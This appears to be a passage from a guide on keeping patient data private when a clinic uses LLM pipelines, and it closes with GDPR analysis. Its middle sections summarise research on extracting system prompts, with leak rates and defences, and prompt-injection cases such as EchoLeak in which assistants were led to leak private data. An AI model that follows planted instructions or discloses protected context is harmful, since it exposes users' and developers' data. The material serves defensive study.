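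People may read the text that a provider keeps. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked internal documents that show people reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Some of the chats contained sensitive personal information. The report concerns ChatGPT, and business contracts often have stricter terms.

When a request passes through several companies, each promise binds only the company that made it. Suppose the clinic turns on its router's ZDR option. The router can promise not to store the text and can use only providers that have made a similar promise. But the provider made that promise to the router, and the clinic has no contract with the provider. If the provider then passes the request to another company, that company may have made no such promise to anyone. Novita's routing error shows that this can happen by accident, and a promise by Novita would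 not have bound MiniMax. Contracts can close some of these gaps, and the GDPR requires them in many cases.

Cornelißen reports that Dragos advises customers to shorten the chain by avoiding reseller marketplaces and buying directly from the model's provider. Dragos also advises them to choose the providers behind a router themselves instead of accepting the default pool, and to check whether the privacy settings really change where requests go.

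If the clinic bought directly from the providers, it would remove the router's two copies of the letter, leaving eight copies at four companies instead of ten at five. A retry could no longer send the letter to a provider the clinic had never heard of. The clinic would lose the single interface and automatic switching when a provider fails.

### When a court overrides the deletion date

A provider may have to keep text it promised to delete. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the data as possible evidence.

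OpenAI said that the preservation order applied to its consumer versions of ChatGPT, to the Team plan for small businesses, and to developers who used its API without a ZDR agreement. It did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers or developers with ZDR. For affected users, the usual 30-day limit on retention no longer applied, and they had no say because they were not parties to the case. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved.

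In a second order, in November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to hand over 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations, randomly sampled and stripped of identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names and numbers does not make every conversation anonymous, since someone who mentions a rare illness and a small town may still be recognisable.

These orders are the best argument for ZDR, because the provider had nothing to preserve for the customers who had it. A court could still, in principle, order a company to begin storing text. The orders also show that a court can extend a stated storage period. The clinic's router and logging service also hold copies, and a court can issue an order to either of them or to the clinic.

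### Questions to put to a provider

An answer from a sales representative, a settings page or a privacy policy is only the company's own claim. A contract term is better because the customer can enforce it, but MiniMax's systems still opened links from requests marked ZDR. An answer counts as verified only if someone other than the provider has checked it, by examining the provider's systems or testing their behaviour from outside, and the check covered the service the customer uses. An audit of a company's office network, for example, provides little evidence about its inference servers. The date matters too, because a single change could create or remove Together's stored samples or Novita's routing.

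| Question | What would count as a verified answer |
|---|---|
| Which companies can receive a request, including after a retry or a failure? | A complete list by name, which the contract makes binding, and traced test requests that reached no one else |
| What do you store in normal operation, including samples for debugging or research? | An independent auditor's inspection of the storage and logging systems of the service in question |
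| What are the exceptions to ZDR, and how long do you keep the data in each case? | A written list in the contract, covering flagged requests, stored features and anything that a security scanner extracts |
| Who can read the text, including contractors? | Access records that an auditor has sampled |
| Whose account does the request run under? (for resellers) | Confirmation from the model's provider that it has authorised the reseller |
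| How would you discover that someone was copying requests? | A description of the monitoring, with results from outside tests of it |
| What do you do when a court or an authority demands data? | A contract term that requires notice wherever the law allows it |

The most important question for a customer to ask is whether the provider would discover a breach. Before Dragos called, the three breached providers could have said in good faith that they knew of none. A provider that plants its own canary tokens, or lets customers do so, can give a better answer than one that points to a clean record. Tests that detect nothing are only slightly reassuring, since they would miss anyone who copied the text and did nothing visible with it.

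If a provider can't or won't say how it handles prompts, the cautious assumption is that it keeps them and that others may read them. The customer can then decide which fields, if any, to send.

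## What studies show about extracting prompts and system prompts

The thieves Dragos caught were inside a provider's systems, and the resellers were already on the route. An outsider without that access can still use the application like any customer, send it a document to read, or watch its network traffic. The outsider might want the system prompt, which the developer wrote and which is usually the same for every user, or other people's prompts, such as the patients' letters. Researchers have recovered system prompts from most of the applications and models they have tried. Recovering someone else's prompt usually takes a weakness in the software or network around the model, so a high success rate for system prompts is little evidence of how often that happens.

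### What a system prompt gives away

A system prompt normally sets the model's role, rules, answer format and available tools. In a pipeline, it may also describe the other models, including which one receives the output next and what that model rejects. SecureFlag, a security-training company, also counts retrieved documents and tool descriptions as hidden context, meaning text that the application adds to the model's input without showing it to the user. Someone who obtained the system prompt of the clinic's drafting model could learn that the pipeline uses a search tool and a second model that checks the drafts, and what that model checks for, without needing access to either.

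In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, where a main agent hands work to specialised subagents. The main agent disclosed its 6,973-token system prompt on request. The subagents refused at first, but the main agent then obtained their prompts too. The prompts showed how the system divides permissions. For example, the agent that explores files may only read them, and another has a list of operations it must not run unless the user explicitly asks. An attacker who knows such exceptions can try to write requests that fit them.

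### How researchers judge success

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) defines leakage as any unauthorised reconstruction of protected instructions, whether word for word, nearly word for word, or only in meaning. Most studies measure just one of these, so their percentages are not comparable.

The strictest test is to put a random code in the system prompt and check whether it appears exactly in an answer. The result is unambiguous, but the test misses leaks in which the model paraphrases all its other instructions without repeating the code.

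Other studies score how similar the recovered text is in meaning to the true prompt. Software converts both texts into embeddings, numerical codes that are close together for texts with similar meanings, and calculates how close they are. A score of 1 means that the codes match, but a failed attempt can still score well above 0, because two texts about the same phone assistant, for example, will resemble each other even if their details differ. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, report attempts that scored about 0.6 without recovering a single important term from the prompt.

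Counting shared words is a worse way to judge a recovered prompt. In an example from the same study, the true prompt told an agent to access the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that told the agent to refuse to do either scored 84 out of 100 on a word-overlap measure, while a correct restatement in a different format scored 27. Li and colleagues therefore also count how many of the prompt's key terms, such as tool names and behavioural limits, appear in the recovered text.

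They also measure how much the recovered prompt helps in a later attack, which tries to make a chatbot abandon its task and print a harmless sentence. The attack worked 13% of the time without a recovered prompt and 77% of the time with the best one. Part of that gain probably comes from the wording, because the attacks that used a recovered prompt were also worded differently, and even prompts from a method that had recovered almost none of the key terms raised the rate to 41%.

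Researchers testing a deployed product often don't have its true prompt to compare with the text they extract. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues asked the developer to confirm the extracted text when they could find contact details. Otherwise, they repeated the same query ten times and counted a leak only if at least seven answers agreed in content and two researchers independently judged it real.

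Zheng and colleagues also relied on agreement, averaging how closely repeated attempts of the same kind matched and how closely different kinds of attempt matched. In tests where they knew the true prompt, this consistency score correlated strongly with accuracy (0.94). They also checked two extracted prompts against outside sources. Their version of Grok's system prompt scored 0.89 against the one its maker, xAI, has published, and their version of a Claude Code subagent's prompt scored 0.94 against text that others had taken from the program's files.

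Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model may invent the same answer every time. Zheng and colleagues tested 41 models through OpenRouter's API, where the caller normally supplies the system prompt. Some models may therefore have had no hidden prompt to reveal and may have described their training instead. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong company as their developer.

### How often extraction works

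In 2023, researchers tried attacks of this kind on 36 commercial AI applications and found 31 of them vulnerable. The recent studies are larger and cover newer models.

Yang and colleagues took 200 applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. Between 81% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform leaked their system prompts, 1,064 of the 1,200 in all. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application did its job, which is enough to copy it. Other contents were rarer:

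| What the leaked prompts also contained | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Details of workflows, such as tool names and inputs | 5.1% |
| Private documents from the application's knowledge base | 4.7% |
| The developer's name, email, phone number or home address | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% |
| The platform's own rules for defending its model | 0.8% |

An API key is a password that one program uses to call another. The 1.6% is about 17 applications, including a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the developer's key to a map service. Most leaks in this sample would embarrass a developer or help a competitor, and a few would let a stranger run up bills or read private files.

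Zheng and colleagues report successful extraction from all 41 models they tested, using a consistency score of 0.7 as the threshold for success. They graded 68% of the extractions as weak, containing little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful. Another 29% recovered detailed rules, and only Grok's contained actual prompt text. The results therefore show that models will describe their instructions, but not that the researchers obtained the actual prompts of all 41.

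The test of five deployed assistants is more informative, because these products certainly have system prompts. The scores measure similarity in meaning. The table compares them with the scores for Raccoon, a fixed set of extraction requests from 2024 that did best among the earlier methods.

| Assistant | Zheng and colleagues | Raccoon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| Codex CLI | 0.671 | 0.589 |
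| Cursor Agent CLI | 0.621 | 0.618 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.680 | 0.450 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.669 | 0.455 |
| Average | 0.703 | 0.606 |

The other two earlier methods averaged 0.503 and 0.420. Unlike the earlier methods, the new one uses an AI agent that chooses each attempt based on what has worked so far on the same target. It improves most on Perplexity and Copilot, where the fixed requests did badly, and hardly at all on Cursor. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open source, so anyone can read their prompts without extracting them. The study's main text does not give the source of the true prompts for the three closed assistants, which makes those scores harder to check. Since failed attempts can reach 0.6 on a similar scale, an average of 0.703 probably means the method recovered the general content of most prompts but missed many details.

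Exact matching is a more reliable way to test whether models leak secrets. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code into the system prompt of each of 363 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, with strict orders never to reveal it. An AI agent guided by a researcher then obtained the code from 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested, for example because they produce only audio. In one stretch of about five and a half hours, the agent worked alone and obtained the code from 59 more models, so an attacker doesn't need much skill or time.

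The newest models from the leading companies did much better. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 all kept the code, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 revealed it. About 2,700 conversations late in the campaign, mostly with the models that had kept the code, produced only one more code. Resistance doesn't always rise with each release, since GPT-5 kept the code and GPT-5.1 revealed it.

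Serpa and colleagues explain why no model is certain to resist extraction. A model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any documents as one stream of text. Developers train it to give the system prompt priority, but this learned behaviour can fail when a request differs from those in training. The 50 models withstood the attempts that this one team made. The test also counted a single success as a leak and used a meaningless code, so it cannot show how often a model would reveal a recognisable patient record.

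The weakest model in a pipeline matters most because each model has its own system prompt. If the clinic uses the newest model to draft its letters and an older, cheaper one to check them, a leak of the checker's prompt may expose information that the drafting model would not have revealed.

### Long prompts and hidden steps

Most extraction studies use a chatbot whose full output the attacker can read. Li and colleagues tested harder conditions, using 150 system prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. An existing attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also did worse when the application showed only the final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool requests, as many agents do.

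They then built a stronger method and tried it on six agents that operate phones, websites and desktop computers. It scored between 0.78 and 0.87 for similarity, but recovered anywhere from 4% to 77% of the key terms. The five older methods recovered no key terms in most cases. Both the chatbots and the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results are better evidence of the effect of long prompts and hidden steps than of how exposed current products are.

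A patient sees even less of the clinic's pipeline, because they get only a reply that a staff member has read, perhaps days after the patient wrote. They also can't send hundreds of queries in an afternoon, so extracting prompts through letters is slow and likely to attract attention.

### What defences achieve

Many developers add a sentence telling the model not to reveal its instructions. In the sample from Yang and colleagues, about 52% of the applications that leaked had one. Zheng and colleagues found that such a sentence lowered the average similarity score by only 6% across four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast). On Claude Opus 4.5, the score rose slightly.

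Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a similar instruction. Against their strongest method, it cut similarity only from 81 to 73 out of 100, but it reduced the share of key terms recovered from 50% to 15%. The model apparently still described its job in general terms but left out most of the specifics. Their method did not try to get around the warning, as a determined attacker would.

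The best-informed defence in *Just Ask* was a system prompt that described the known kinds of attack and how to respond to each. It lowered the average similarity score from 0.719 to 0.587, or 18.4%, which is not the share of text it protected. Because failed extractions can still score high, the real protection may be larger than this figure suggests, but every model still scored above 0.5.

Better wording can help older models too. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets and kept the 46 that models protected when asked directly. When they disguised the request as a harmless task, the models often complied. They then had another model rewrite each prompt into explicit rules, including one that confidentiality overrides any other request, and repeated the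 attacks. The table shows the results for one of the more effective disguises.

| Model | Leaked before rewriting | Leaked after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 54% |
| Mistral Small | 66% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77% | 50% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 50% | 29% |

The rewriting cut the average leak rate from 75% to 37%, but Llama 3 8B leaked slightly more often with the rewriting under three of the other disguises. All seven models are small or older. Testing an application only by asking it directly for its instructions can miss leaks, since all 46 prompts had passed that test.

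Stronger defences exist, but they can make answers worse. Yang and colleagues tested two that replace the readable system prompt with numerical codes that steer the model in the same way. On Llama 3.1 8B, these had a leak score of 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.6 to 7.1 for protective wording. Answer quality, on a similar scale, was 4.4 to 5.3 instead of 7.1 to 7.6. The researchers' own defence leaves the prompt readable and adds a short trained code after the warning to keep the model's attention on the warning. It protected about as well as the other two and made the application over 33% more usable on average. All three need access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a model through an outside provider can't install them.

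### What must never go into a system prompt

There are reasonable objections to treating all this as a serious leak. A paraphrase is not a copy, some companies publish their prompts, and one public collection holds prompts that outsiders extracted from more than 30 AI products. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It places the real risk in what the prompt contains and what the application relies on the prompt to enforce.

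The evidence supports OWASP's position. The 1.6% of leaking applications with access secrets in their prompts would have had just as serious a problem if extraction were difficult, because the router, the provider and the logging service could read those secrets anyway. The objection about paraphrase also matters less than it seems, because although a paraphrased password is useless to a thief, a paraphrased diagnosis or refund eligibility rule is as useful as the original.

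A developer should write a system prompt on the assumption that users will read it. That rules out:

- passwords, API keys and the addresses and logins of databases
- personal data about patients, customers, staff or the developer
- confidential documents pasted in as background
- limits and permissions that nothing else enforces

The orchestrator can keep a tool's key and add it when calling the tool, so the model never sees the key. For the last item, enforcement, OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt contains a daily transaction limit. Customers may know the limit, but if only the prompt enforces it, anyone who talks the model out of its instructions can exceed it. Ordinary program code should check the amount. In the clinic's pipeline, the same reasoning applies to a rule that the model must not discuss one patient with another. The safe design never gives the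 model the other patient's data.

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list renamed the system prompt entry "hidden context exposure" to cover more than the system prompt. The wider name fits pipelines better, since the hidden context may include a document about someone other than the user.

### Documents that make an assistant disclose data

An attacker can exploit this hidden context without talking to the model. Assistants read emails, web pages and shared files, and a model may follow instructions planted in them. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to a company's mail and files. According to Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, Copilot sent out secrets without the user clicking on anything, because the application automatically processed formatting in the assistant's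 answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025.

Serpa and colleagues list two demonstrations that came before EchoLeak. In 2024, a message in a public Slack channel led Slack's assistant to leak data from private channels. In 2025, a planted report on the code-hosting site GitHub led a developer's assistant to publish private code. In each case, the assistant could read text from strangers, access private data and send data out. The clinic's drafting pipeline can do all three, because anyone can write a letter and the outside search tool accepts any query the pipeline sends.

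Attackers have begun to use prompt injection outside research. Wiz reports that the security company Forcepoint catalogued ten real examples in April 2026, some hidden in text that people can't see but models can read. Known damage is still limited. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes few recorded incidents, although OWASP again ranks prompt injection as the top LLM risk.

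Filters that look for planted instructions help, but Wiz says they don't stop attackers who adapt. It recommends separating privileges, so that the part of a system that reads text from strangers cannot also reach private data or send messages. The clinic could have its software build the search query from a fixed list of medical topics, so the model couldn't send free text to the search company.

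### Patterns in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the text sent between the clinic and a provider, but not its size or timing. Many services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption adds a fixed amount to the size of each piece, so anyone watching the network sees a sequence of sizes and pauses that depends on the answer.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this sequence reveals the topic. They chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and sent 28 models 100 phrasings of the question, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained software to tell the two groups apart from sizes and timing alone, then tested it on phrasings it had not seen. For 17 of the models, it scored above 98%, where 100% is perfect separation. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models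 (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), perhaps because they send more tokens at a time.

A realistic observer would look for a rare topic in a large amount of other traffic. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or calculated that if one conversation in 10,000 were relevant, the software could find 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations without any false alarms. The observer would learn only the topic, and would have to train the software for each topic in advance.

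The researchers tried to fix the leak by adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups, and inserting dummy data. Each method reduced the leak but did not remove it. Providers have added some countermeasures since the researchers informed them. Nobody watches the clinic's drafts appear word by word, so it can simply turn off streaming and receive each answer whole, which removes the sequence that the software learned from. An observer could still see the total size and time, and earlier research summarised in *Whisper Leak* found that time alone can reveal details such as which language a model is translating into. All the clinic's letters leave from the same server, so the traffic alone would not connect a topic with a particular patient.

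### Shared caches and embeddings

Providers often store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt so that they can answer the next prompt with the same beginning faster. If several customers share this cache, one of them can submit a guess and learn from the speed of the answer whether somebody else recently sent the same text. McDonald and Bar Or summarise research that recovered other users' prompts in this way. In 2025, Gu and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that seven providers, including OpenAI, were sharing caches between users. Because the attacker has to guess the text, standard letters and forms with a few personal details are more exposed than free text. Providers can fix this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, and customers can ask whether their provider does so.

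Many applications store documents as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a model search the documents by meaning. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that software can often turn these numbers back into words, though developers may assume that they are anonymous. The software recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and it recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages are harder to reconstruct.

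Anyone who obtains a database of embeddings and can use the model that produced them may therefore be able to read much of the original text. If the clinic added a search over old letters, its inventory would need one row for the company that computes the embeddings, which receives the letters themselves, and another for the company that stores the embeddings. When a patient's letter has to be deleted, its embeddings have to be deleted too.

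## What GDPR data minimisation requires of each call

A call can leak only what it contains, and EU law limits the personal data it may contain, even if no leak ever occurs. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers information about any identifiable person and treats almost anything done with it as "processing", including sending it to another company. The clinic therefore needs a justification for every call that contains part of a patient's letter.

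### The rule and its tests

Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. What is necessary depends on the purpose, which Article 5(1)(b) requires the organisation to specify in advance. "Answering this patient's question" is a usable purpose, but "improving our service" is too vague because almost any data could serve it.

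Data are relevant if they have a real connection with the purpose. A diagnosis is relevant to a question about medicine, but an insurance number is not. Necessity is harder to satisfy. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* repeats the GDPR's explanation that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means.

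Lawyers read "adequate" in two ways, neither of which sets a maximum amount of data. English-speaking regulators usually take it to mean sufficient, so a clinic also breaks the rule if it cuts so much from a letter that the model's reply is wrong. Thomas Helbing's *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, a commentary by a German lawyer, treats adequacy as the last step of a proportionality review, after relevance and necessity. On that reading, even useful data can be too much for a minor purpose.

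Article 25 requires an organisation to build data minimisation into its systems when it plans the processing, taking account of cost and available technology. By default, the organisation may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers the amount collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and who has access. The words "each specific purpose" are the best legal support for judging a pipeline call by call, since drafting a reply, checking it and measuring response times are different purposes. An orchestrator that attaches the whole history to every call does not, by default, limit the data to what each purpose requires.

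Under Article 5(2), the organisation must also be able to show that it complies. The inventory can provide much of this evidence if each row has a sixth entry stating why the recipient needs each field. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Article 5 principles.

Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. The clinic can probably use the exception for providing health care, which requires that the processing be necessary and that a professional bound by secrecy be responsible for it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets "health data" broadly. In October 2024 it held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. Almost any item that connects a named person with the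 clinic may therefore be health data, including the date of an appointment.

### Does a better answer make the data necessary?

Models often answer better with more context, so a developer may argue that sending the full letter is necessary. This argument has some legal support. In *Huber* (2008), a case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals, the Court accepted that such a register could be necessary if it let the authorities apply the law more effectively. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, asks in its December 2024 opinion on AI models whether a less intrusive method would achieve the purpose just as effectively. A shortened letter fails that test if it produces worse medical replies. The developer can also argue that nobody knows in advance which remark in a letter will matter.

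Two recent judgments weaken the argument. In *Schrems v Meta* (October 2024), the Court held that data minimisation bars a social network from targeting advertising with all the personal data it has obtained, without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. More data would presumably have improved the targeting, but the Court still required limits. The case concerned advertising, so it does not settle how much personal data a clinic may use to answer its own patients.

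*Mousse* (January 2025) is closer to the clinic's situation. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The French regulator had accepted this partly because these titles are customary. The Court held that a company can justify processing as necessary for a contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. SNCF Connect could have used a gender-neutral greeting.

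A customer's gender might also matter to the company in some cases, such as on night trains with carriages reserved for one gender. The Court said that this could not justify asking every customer for theirs. By the same reasoning, a patient's age matters in some letters, but that does not justify sending the date of birth with all of them.

The two positions are closer than they look when applied to single fields. Better answers are a good reason to send the patient's medicine but not their phone number, because removing a phone number does not make medical advice worse. For doubtful fields, the developer can run the same invented letters with and without the field and have clinicians compare the replies. If the replies are better with the field, that supports sending it. Without such a test, the organisation is guessing that the field might help, and Article 5(2) puts the burden of proof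 on the organisation.

The outcome can still depend on how the clinic defines its purpose. If the purpose is "the best possible reply", the clinic can argue that nearly everything in the letter is necessary, while "a correct answer to the question asked" excludes most of it. The Court has not yet ruled on how narrowly an organisation must define the purpose of a call to a language model.

### The clinic's 12 items

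Suppose the patient's letter asks whether a blood test is due and whether to take the diabetes medicine that morning. The clinic's policy sets the date of the next test by counting from the last appointment. The drafting model must answer both questions, the checking model must verify both answers against the policy, and the search tool must find guidance on the medicine.

| Item | Drafting | Checking | Search | Reason |
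|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | No | No | No | The clinic's server can add the greeting afterwards |
| Date of birth | No | No | No | Neither answer depends on age here |
| Home address | No | No | No | Only the envelope needs it |
| Phone number | No | No | No | Nobody is calling the patient |
| Email address | No | No | No | The clinic's server sends the reply |
| Patient number | No | No | No | The clinic's server matches the reply to the patient |
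| Insurance number | No | No | No | The letter is not about payment |
| Diagnosis | Yes | Yes | No | The advice can differ if the medicine treats several conditions |
| Medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both the advice and the search are about it |
| Date of last appointment | Yes | Yes | No | It determines whether the test is due |
| Doctor's name | No | No | No | The clinic's server can add the signature |
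| Relative's name | No | No | No | Neither question concerns the relative |

The drafting and checking calls need three items each, and the search needs one. Both models currently receive all 12, so nine of the items sent to each are leaks in the sense used here, even if every company keeps its promises.

Some of these decisions are open to challenge. A strict reviewer might object to sending the appointment date, because ordinary code on the clinic's server can work out whether the test is due and send only "due" or "not due". A doctor might want the model to know the patient's age, since advice on stopping a medicine before a test can differ for frail patients. An age band would usually meet that need without the date of birth. The relative's name is the easiest to exclude, because the relative never wrote to the clinic and may not know that their name is in its systems.

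The table applies only to this type of letter. A complaint about a bill would need the insurance number and probably no diagnosis, so the clinic should make a short table for each common type and sort the letters on its own server. The letter's free text is also a problem because it may mention an unusual job or a family event that none of the 12 items covers. The models need the patient's questions, but not necessarily in the patient's own words.

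### Who answers for a provider behind a router

The GDPR assigns different duties to controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf and follow its instructions. The clinic is the controller for its letters. The router, the checking company and the logging service are normally its processors.

The drafting provider's role depends on the contracts. If the router buys the provider's service and resells it, the provider is a sub-processor, a processor hired by another processor. If the clinic has its own account with the provider and uses the router only to forward requests, the provider is the clinic's direct processor.

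Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a binding contract that describes the processing and the types of data. Among other duties, the contract must oblige the processor to:

- act only on the controller's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad
- keep the data secure and bind its staff to confidentiality
- help the controller respond to people who exercise their rights
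- delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or national law requires storage
- give the controller the information it needs for audits

A processor may not hire a sub-processor without the controller's written authorisation. The authorisation can be general, but then the processor must tell the controller about any planned change so that the controller can object. In either case, the processor must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them. This partly closes the gap in the chain of ZDR promises, because the clinic can hold the router responsible for a provider with which the clinic has no contract.

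Automatic switching between providers is difficult to fit into these rules. If a provider fails and the router sends the retry to a company the clinic never authorised, the retry breaches Article 28. The EDPB said in an October 2024 opinion that controllers should have the name and contact details of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times. The clinic can meet this by limiting the router to a fixed list of providers. It could hardly do so on a reseller marketplace that picks the seller, and a seller using a stolen account cannot offer the sufficient guarantees that Article 28 requires.

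### When a provider works for itself

Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means itself becomes a controller for that processing. The clearest example is a provider training a model on customers' prompts for its own benefit. The same happens when OpenRouter uses prompts to improve its product, which customers allow in exchange for a discount, or when a rating button gives the provider a conversation for training. The search company is probably also a controller, since it handles queries under its own policy.

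Sending data to another controller is a new disclosure for someone else's purpose. The clinic would need a legal basis for it and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. The exception for providing health care is unlikely to cover improving a software product. If the clinic accepted the discount or left the rating button on, its processor contract would not justify the disclosure.

Safety monitoring is less clear-cut because a provider that checks prompts for misuse protects both its customers and itself. Many providers' terms describe them as controllers for that purpose, but regulators look at who actually makes the decisions, not just at the label in the contract. A customer can ask the provider to list separately what it does on instruction and what it does for its own reasons.

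### When the clinic needs an impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, evaluates whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. Under the GDPR, large-scale processing of health data is one case that always requires an assessment. Under its preamble, processing by a single doctor should not count as large-scale.

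Regulators list nine warning signs in their guidelines and generally expect an assessment if two are present, even from a small clinic. The clinic's pipeline has at least three: sensitive data, people in a vulnerable position and new technology. If the assessment shows a high risk that the clinic cannot reduce, the clinic must consult its regulator before it starts using the pipeline. The inventory and the table of 12 items supply much of the content for the assessment.

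### Calls that leave the EU

A call to a company outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) must also comply with the transfer rules in Articles 44 to 49 of the GDPR. These rules also cover onward transfers, in which the first foreign recipient passes the data to another country. The clinic might never notice if a US hosting company forwarded its prompt to the Chinese lab that made the model, but that transfer would need its own legal ground.

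The simplest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data adequately. Transfers then need no specific authorisation. For the United States, a decision of July 2023 covers only companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, in September 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020, so a careful contract includes a fallback ground.

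When the recipient's country has no adequacy decision, the exporter and the recipient usually sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses. These are enough only if people also have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies, so the exporter has to check whether the law of the recipient's country undermines them. Remote access from another country can count as a transfer even if the data stay on a European server. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because it had not shown that Europeans' data received equivalent protection when accessed remotely by staff in China, which has no adequacy decision. TikTok has challenged the regulator's decision.

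Article 49 has exceptions for special situations, including explicit consent from a person who has been told of the risks, but they suit the clinic badly. Public authorities exercising official powers cannot use the consent exception. The exception for an organisation's "compelling legitimate interests" excludes repeated transfers, which a pipeline that handles letters every day makes.

Article 48 deals with foreign court orders like the one that made OpenAI preserve its customers' chats. A non-EU order requiring a company to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, though the company may have another ground for the transfer. A judge in New York does not have to follow Article 48, so a provider with computers in the United States can face an American order that conflicts with its European duties. The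 clinic can be sure that data are out of reach of such an order only if it does not send them to the provider.

### Coded prompts after EDPS v SRB

Instead of removing a field, the clinic could pseudonymise it by replacing it with a code and keeping the key on its own server. If the coded letter is no longer personal data for the drafting provider, many of the rules above may stop applying to the provider. In September 2025, the Court of Justice addressed whether pseudonymised data is still personal data for a recipient.

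The dispute began with the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte under alphanumeric codes. Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between nuance and caution* that the SRB had filtered and grouped the comments, that Deloitte had no access to the registration data, and that the codes were meant to let the SRB prove later that it had considered every comment. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but the General Court annulled its decision in 2023.

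*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the appeal, reports three findings. A personal opinion is information about its author, so the EDPS did not have to examine each comment's content, purpose or effects. Coded data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The duty to inform people, however, depends on whether the controller can identify them when it collects the data, and the SRB could identify the people who commented. The Court set aside the earlier judgment and sent the case back to the General Court.

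The case arose under the regulation that covers EU institutions. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that this regulation and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, so the ruling is a guide for private companies too.

The coded letter remains personal data for the clinic because it holds the key. The clinic must still tell patients which companies receive their letters, keep to data minimisation and satisfy Article 9. For the provider, the letter may not be personal data. According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the Court made this depend on the recipient being unable to reverse the coding, even by cross-checking the data against other information.

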